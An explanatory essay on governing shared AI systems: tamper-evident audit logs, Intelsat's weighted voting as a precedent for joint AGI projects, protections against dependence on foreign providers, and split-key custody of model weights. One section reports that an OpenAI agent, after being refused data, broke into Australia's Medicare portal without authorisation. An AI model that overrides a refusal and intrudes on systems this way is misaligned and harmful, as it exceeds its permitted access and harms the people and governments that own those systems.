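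Larger logs arrange the codes in a tree, so a person can check one entry without downloading the rest. In a log of about a million entries, this check requires only 20 codes. Web browsers already use this method to check the certificates that identify websites.

The method can also protect private records. A police department could publish only the code for each licence-plate search and reveal the details later to a judge or auditor. It would first have to add a long random number to each record, because a computer could otherwise try every possible plate and find the one that produced a code. California's standard car plates, which have a digit, three letters and three digits, allow only about 176 million combinations.

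None of this ensures that an entry is true. If an officer types a false reason for a search, the log permanently records that false reason. In San Francisco, a perfect log would have shown 299 searches by an authorised California agency. The problem would have been exposed only if the agency had been required to say who asked for the searches and had answered honestly.

A city also cannot tell from a log alone whether the log is complete. San Diego's board pointed out that Flock's logs probably covered only activity within the police department's own part of the system. Someone who reached the data through the underlying Amazon servers might leave no entry, and the board saw "no practical independent way" to check. It recommended asking Flock for a written assurance, which would give the city grounds for a complaint if the assurance is false.

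A city can make omissions harder by building the log into the system, so that a search does not run until it has been logged. The San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *A Guide for Complying with the TRUST Ordinance* (2026) suggests a similar control that stops a program from proceeding without a traceable incident number. Auditors can also compare the log with records that other people keep. If a supplier bills the city for 50,000 uses of a model in a month and the log shows 42,000, somebody has to account for the other 8,000.

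## AI systems shared between countries

San Diego could stop using licence-plate readers because its own council had the power to withdraw permission. A national government that relies on a foreign frontier model has less control, because the company can change or withdraw the model and answers to another government. The dependent government can influence those decisions only through its contract, its own laws and diplomacy. If several governments owned a model together, they would vote on what happens to it.

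### How Intelsat weighted its votes

People who propose joint AI projects often cite the Manhattan Project or CERN, the European physics laboratory, as models. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, suggests Intelsat instead. Intelsat was a consortium, founded in 1964, that owned and ran a global system of communications satellites. Its service was both commercial and strategically important to governments, as advanced AI is.

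The UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) gave each of the 19 countries on its founding list a quota, which set the country's share of costs and ownership, and its votes. The United States had 61%, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each. The quotas were based on estimates of telephone traffic. Long domestic calls also counted, so calls to places like Hawaii raised the American share.

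Members were supposed to seek unanimity. If they failed, a majority of the votes cast settled ordinary matters, so the United States, with 61 of the 100 votes, could decide them alone as long as enough other members attended. Fourteen kinds of major decision, including budgets, large contracts and satellite launches, needed at least 12.5 more votes than the largest member held, which made the threshold 73.5.

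The United States could therefore block a major decision but not pass one alone. The other 18 countries had 39 points between them, so they could pass nothing without it. Britain and France together had enough votes to reach the required majority with the United States, but France and West Germany fell 0.3 points short.

If members had not decided within 60 days, the agreement lowered the margin from 12.5 points to 8.5 for some decisions about building the first global system. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 points. So the 15 European members, with 30.5 points, could block a contract for 60 days, but the United States could then pass it with those three allies.

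Forethought gives the initial American share as 60.1%, but the agreement's annex lists 61.0%, which also fits the other rules better. New members could take at most 17% of the total, reducing the founders' shares proportionally, so an initial American share of 61% could fall no lower than 50.6% (61 × 0.83). An initial share of 60.1% could have fallen just below half.

The table compares these rules with two alternatives for the same 19 countries.

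| Rule | Needed to pass | Could the US pass it alone? | Could the US block it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat, ordinary decisions | A majority of votes cast | Yes, with a quorum | Yes |
| Intelsat, major decisions | 73.5 points | No | Yes |
| Intelsat, some major decisions after 60 days | 69.5 points | No | Yes |
| One country, one vote, with a two-thirds majority | 13 countries | No | No |
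| Unanimity | 19 countries | No | Yes, and so could any other member |

Under one country, one vote, the Europeans could have outvoted the United States, which paid 61% of the bill. A unanimity rule would have let Vatican City stop a launch, though its share of the initial $200 million budget was only $100,000, and each new member would have made agreement less likely. Weighted voting avoided these problems, but it gave little say to countries that made few telephone calls, even though the system was meant to serve the whole world.

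The United States kept some advantage under the voting rules. The Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), a private company that Congress had created, cast the American votes and managed the system. Its management fee was one of the fourteen major decisions, so it could not set its own pay. Forethought reports that most decisions were unanimous, but members who know how a vote would go have less reason to force one.

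### How the American veto weakened

The United States got favourable terms for Intelsat in 1964 partly by promising to renegotiate them. The permanent rules took effect in February 1973 and appear in the United Nations Treaty Series as *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981). They tied each member's investment to its use of the satellites and capped any one governor's vote on the board at 40%, however much the governor's country invested. The other governors shared any excess equally.

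A substantive decision could now pass in two ways. The first required at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes, so a member with 40% could still block this route by itself. The second required all but three of the governors, regardless of their share of the votes, and so could override a large member's veto. Even at the 40% cap, the United States therefore needed three other governors to join it in blocking a decision.

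Intelsat also had an assembly in which each country had one vote and substantive decisions required a two-thirds majority. The assembly could recommend general policies and approve amendments, but the board ran the satellites, so an equal vote in the assembly did not give small countries equal power over spending decisions.

Members kept considerable freedom outside the consortium. A country that wanted its own domestic satellites had to consult the board first, and one that wanted a separate international system had to consult the assembly. Each body had six months to respond, but could only make recommendations. Satellites used solely for national security were exempt. Any country could leave on three months' notice.

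Intelsat achieved global satellite coverage in 1969, five years after it was founded. Domestic, regional and cable competitors later took much of its business, and it became a private company in 2001. Its early record shows that governments can run a valuable technology jointly when one of them has most of the votes. It is weaker evidence that they could do the same with AI, because the United States had a large lead in satellites and its allies had no realistic alternative. AI developers depend on Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese chip factories, which gives other countries more bargaining power but could also slow negotiations.

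### An Intelsat for advanced AI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns the precedent into a draft treaty for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The note is tentative, and its author expects many of the details to be wrong.

The project would have nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Taiwan would not be a founder, to improve the chances of China joining later. The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other founders 15% between them. The treaty would reserve 10% for countries that follow its rules, and later members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23%.

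Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority of votes, which the United States would have alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or publishing its files, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. For these, the United States would need at least five other founders to agree.

The draft treaty at the end of the note leaves out the second condition, which could let the United States publish a model's files without any other government's consent. Companies may buy shares but may not vote. If only voting shares count towards the total and companies buy 22 of the 23 points on sale, the voting shares add up to 78, and the American 52 is exactly two-thirds. The rule in the main text would prevent this, so a real treaty would need to keep the founders' separate vote.

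Members would give up more than Intelsat's members did. They could still train smaller models, but would need the project's approval for any training run above 10^27 operations, ten times the threshold in the American state laws. The draft gives no member a separate right to refuse a model on its own territory. Unlike the Intelsat agreements, it also has no withdrawal clause.

Countries outside the project would have to accept the same limit on training to stay in good standing. In return they would get a share of the profits, access to some models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Those that refused would lose all AI-related trade. Forethought concedes that this small group of founders is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but doubts that the United States would accept anything broader.

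According to the note, a project led by the United Nations would be more legitimate but vulnerable to deadlock in the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. It would also probably require more concessions to authoritarian governments.

Another design would leave development to one or more companies and encourage investors from many countries to buy their shares. Foreign investors could help choose a company's directors, normally with votes in proportion to their shares, but would have no direct vote on whether to release an AI system. The government where the company operates would still set the rules, perhaps within an international agreement. This design would be easier to set up than a treaty organisation, but a country too poor to buy many shares would gain almost no influence.

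### When the provider is in another country

A government can lose access to an AI system because of a decision made abroad, on which it had no vote. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies from using its models if they are more than half owned by firms based in places where it does not offer the models, such as China. The rule applies wherever the company operates, so a Chinese-owned business in Singapore could lose access to Claude even if Singapore's government wanted the business to have it.

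Governments can also limit the sharing of AI models between countries. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of the most advanced unpublished models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. The department abandoned the rule in May, two days before companies had to comply. Both decisions would have changed the legal position of a foreign government planning to host such a model, but that government would have had no say in either.

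State bodies can also lose access to a provider's services. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after reports that the unit had stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft did not publicly list the AI services, so a frontier model may not have been among them. The case shows that a provider can enforce its terms of use even against another country's military. People who objected to the surveillance had good reason to welcome the decision, but a provider could also cut off a customer with a stronger claim to the service.

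### What a government can keep under its own control

Suppose Portugal's tax authority uses an American developer's model to answer letters. It could ask for four kinds of protection.

| Protection | What Portugal gains | What the provider keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Data residency: the provider stores letters and replies in Portugal | Easier access for Portuguese courts and auditors | The model, its updates and the power to end the service |
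| Local hosting: the model runs on computers in Portugal | Processing inside the country, and possibly service during a network failure abroad | Control of the weights and software, unless the contract transfers it |
| A national copy of the weights | The technical ability to run the model without the provider | Future versions, technical support and any limits in the licence |
| Exit rights: notice, return of data and help with moving | Time to change supplier | The model itself, and its freedom to stop serving Portugal after the notice period |

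Data residency, which means storing data in a particular country, only partly protects it from foreign access. A provider may store letters in Portugal but send them abroad for the model to process, unless the contract forbids it. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can also require a company under US jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, wherever the data is stored. Encryption with a key that only Portugal holds would protect stored letters, but the model normally has to process a letter unencrypted to answer it.

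How much control Portugal gains from local hosting also depends on who operates the computers. If the model needs a regular signal from the provider to keep running, the provider can switch it off from California. Portugal could require a version that runs without any outside connection, but its own staff would then have to install security fixes and watch for misuse.

A national copy of a model is the best protection against a sudden cut-off, but the country has to keep it usable. Portugal, for example, would need chips, electricity and engineers to run its copy, which would fall behind as the provider released better models. The developer also could not recall the copy if the model were later judged unsafe. Governments can already download some models because their developers publish the weights, but a company may be unwilling to hand over its most valuable model.

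Exit rights are useful only if they allow enough time to replace the system. If the provider must give 30 days' notice but Portugal needs 90 days to buy and test a replacement, the tax authority will have no tested system for 60 days. To cover the gap, Portugal could keep a second supplier ready or retain enough staff to answer letters by hand. A notice period or penalty clause is unlikely to keep the service running if an American law forbids it, because the provider will obey its own government.

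EU supervision of models gives Portugal some further protection. The EU can withdraw a dangerous model, but it cannot make a foreign company keep supplying a useful one.

### The Medicare portal in Australia

All four measures protect only customers. They would not have helped Australia in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent broke into a government website during an internal test. The site publishes statistics for Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. The government had no chance to consent to the test or refuse it.

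Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released to parliament. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, was researching medical spending. Early on 19 June it failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found a way to make the Medicare server carry out its instructions without a password. It read parts of internal files and created a small test file.

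In *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*, Jose and Thomas (2026) report that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent "didn't accept no for an answer". The breached portal held aggregated statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

Albanese also said three other government sites might have been affected. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* reports that officials later described the agent's contact with these sites as authorised access to public information. That description does not fully fit the documents, which record the failed attempt at the health institute. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal* lists the institute among the three sites investigators were examining.

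OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of past agent activity. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, on 10 September. This was 83 days after the break-in and at least 29 days after OpenAI's staff knew about it. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, and nobody at the agency noticed it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived, and Albanese announced it on 24 September.

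OpenAI was therefore responsible for most of the delay, but Australia's systems had failed to detect the intrusion and its officials were slow to pass on the warning. A legal duty to report could have shortened OpenAI's part of the delay. If OpenAI had been required to tell Australia within 72 hours of recording the incident, the government would have known by 15 August at the latest. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois would not have ensured this, because the incident reports they require go to American state officials and cover a narrower set of harms.

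Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told reporters that governments should first consider enforcing existing laws against hacking. Those laws might punish a company after an intrusion, but a prosecutor may have to show that somebody intended it, and OpenAI says it did not intend what its models did. The Australian government set up a task force, and the incident has strengthened its case for AI safety legislation in 2027.

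Joint ownership would have given Australia more influence only if the owners' rules had covered testing. Forethought's draft treaty makes deployment a major decision but does not mention tests on systems connected to the internet. The Medicare agent was an internal model, so a vote on deployment would have come too late.

### Who should hold the copies?

Joint owners would also have to decide where to keep the weights. A government with a complete copy can keep using a model if its partners cut it off. But it can also ignore a joint decision to withdraw the model, and every extra copy gives thieves another target. If each of nine founders kept a copy, and each copy had an independent 1% chance of being stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 8.6% a year.

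A commenter on a forum post of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought it might be impossible to stop AI technology from spreading beyond a multilateral project, and that this alone could make such a project undesirable. Intelsat did not face this problem, because a satellite cannot be copied like a computer file.

Forethought proposes encrypting the weights and dividing them among the founders, so that unlocking them would require two-thirds to agree. One way to do this is secret sharing, which splits the decryption key into nine pieces. Any six pieces reconstruct the key, but five reveal nothing about it. The United States could not open the weights alone, and any four founders could keep them locked. Six of the other founders could unlock them over American objections, which the US government might find hard to accept.

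The method protects weights in storage better than weights in use. A data centre normally has to decrypt a model to run it, and a government that seized the building while the model was running might be able to copy the decrypted weights. Half the project's computing power would be in the United States, so this risk would matter most to the other eight founders. Specialised chips can keep weights encrypted outside the processor, but the founders would then have to trust the chips' designers. Forethought proposes split weights only "if technically feasible".

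The founders would also have access to switches that shut down the data centres. The note does not specify whether one government could use them alone. If it could, and each of the nine had an independent 2% chance per year of doing so by mistake, the chance of a mistaken shutdown would be about 17% per year. Requiring several governments to agree would reduce that risk but make it harder to stop an American seizure quickly.

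A treaty could set different rules for models according to the damage a stolen copy might do. Members could hold full copies of older models that had passed joint safety tests, so that their hospitals and tax offices could keep running during a dispute. The newest weights would stay under the split key until the founders voted to release them. Each government would depend on its partners for the most capable model, but its partners could not recall the older models it already held.
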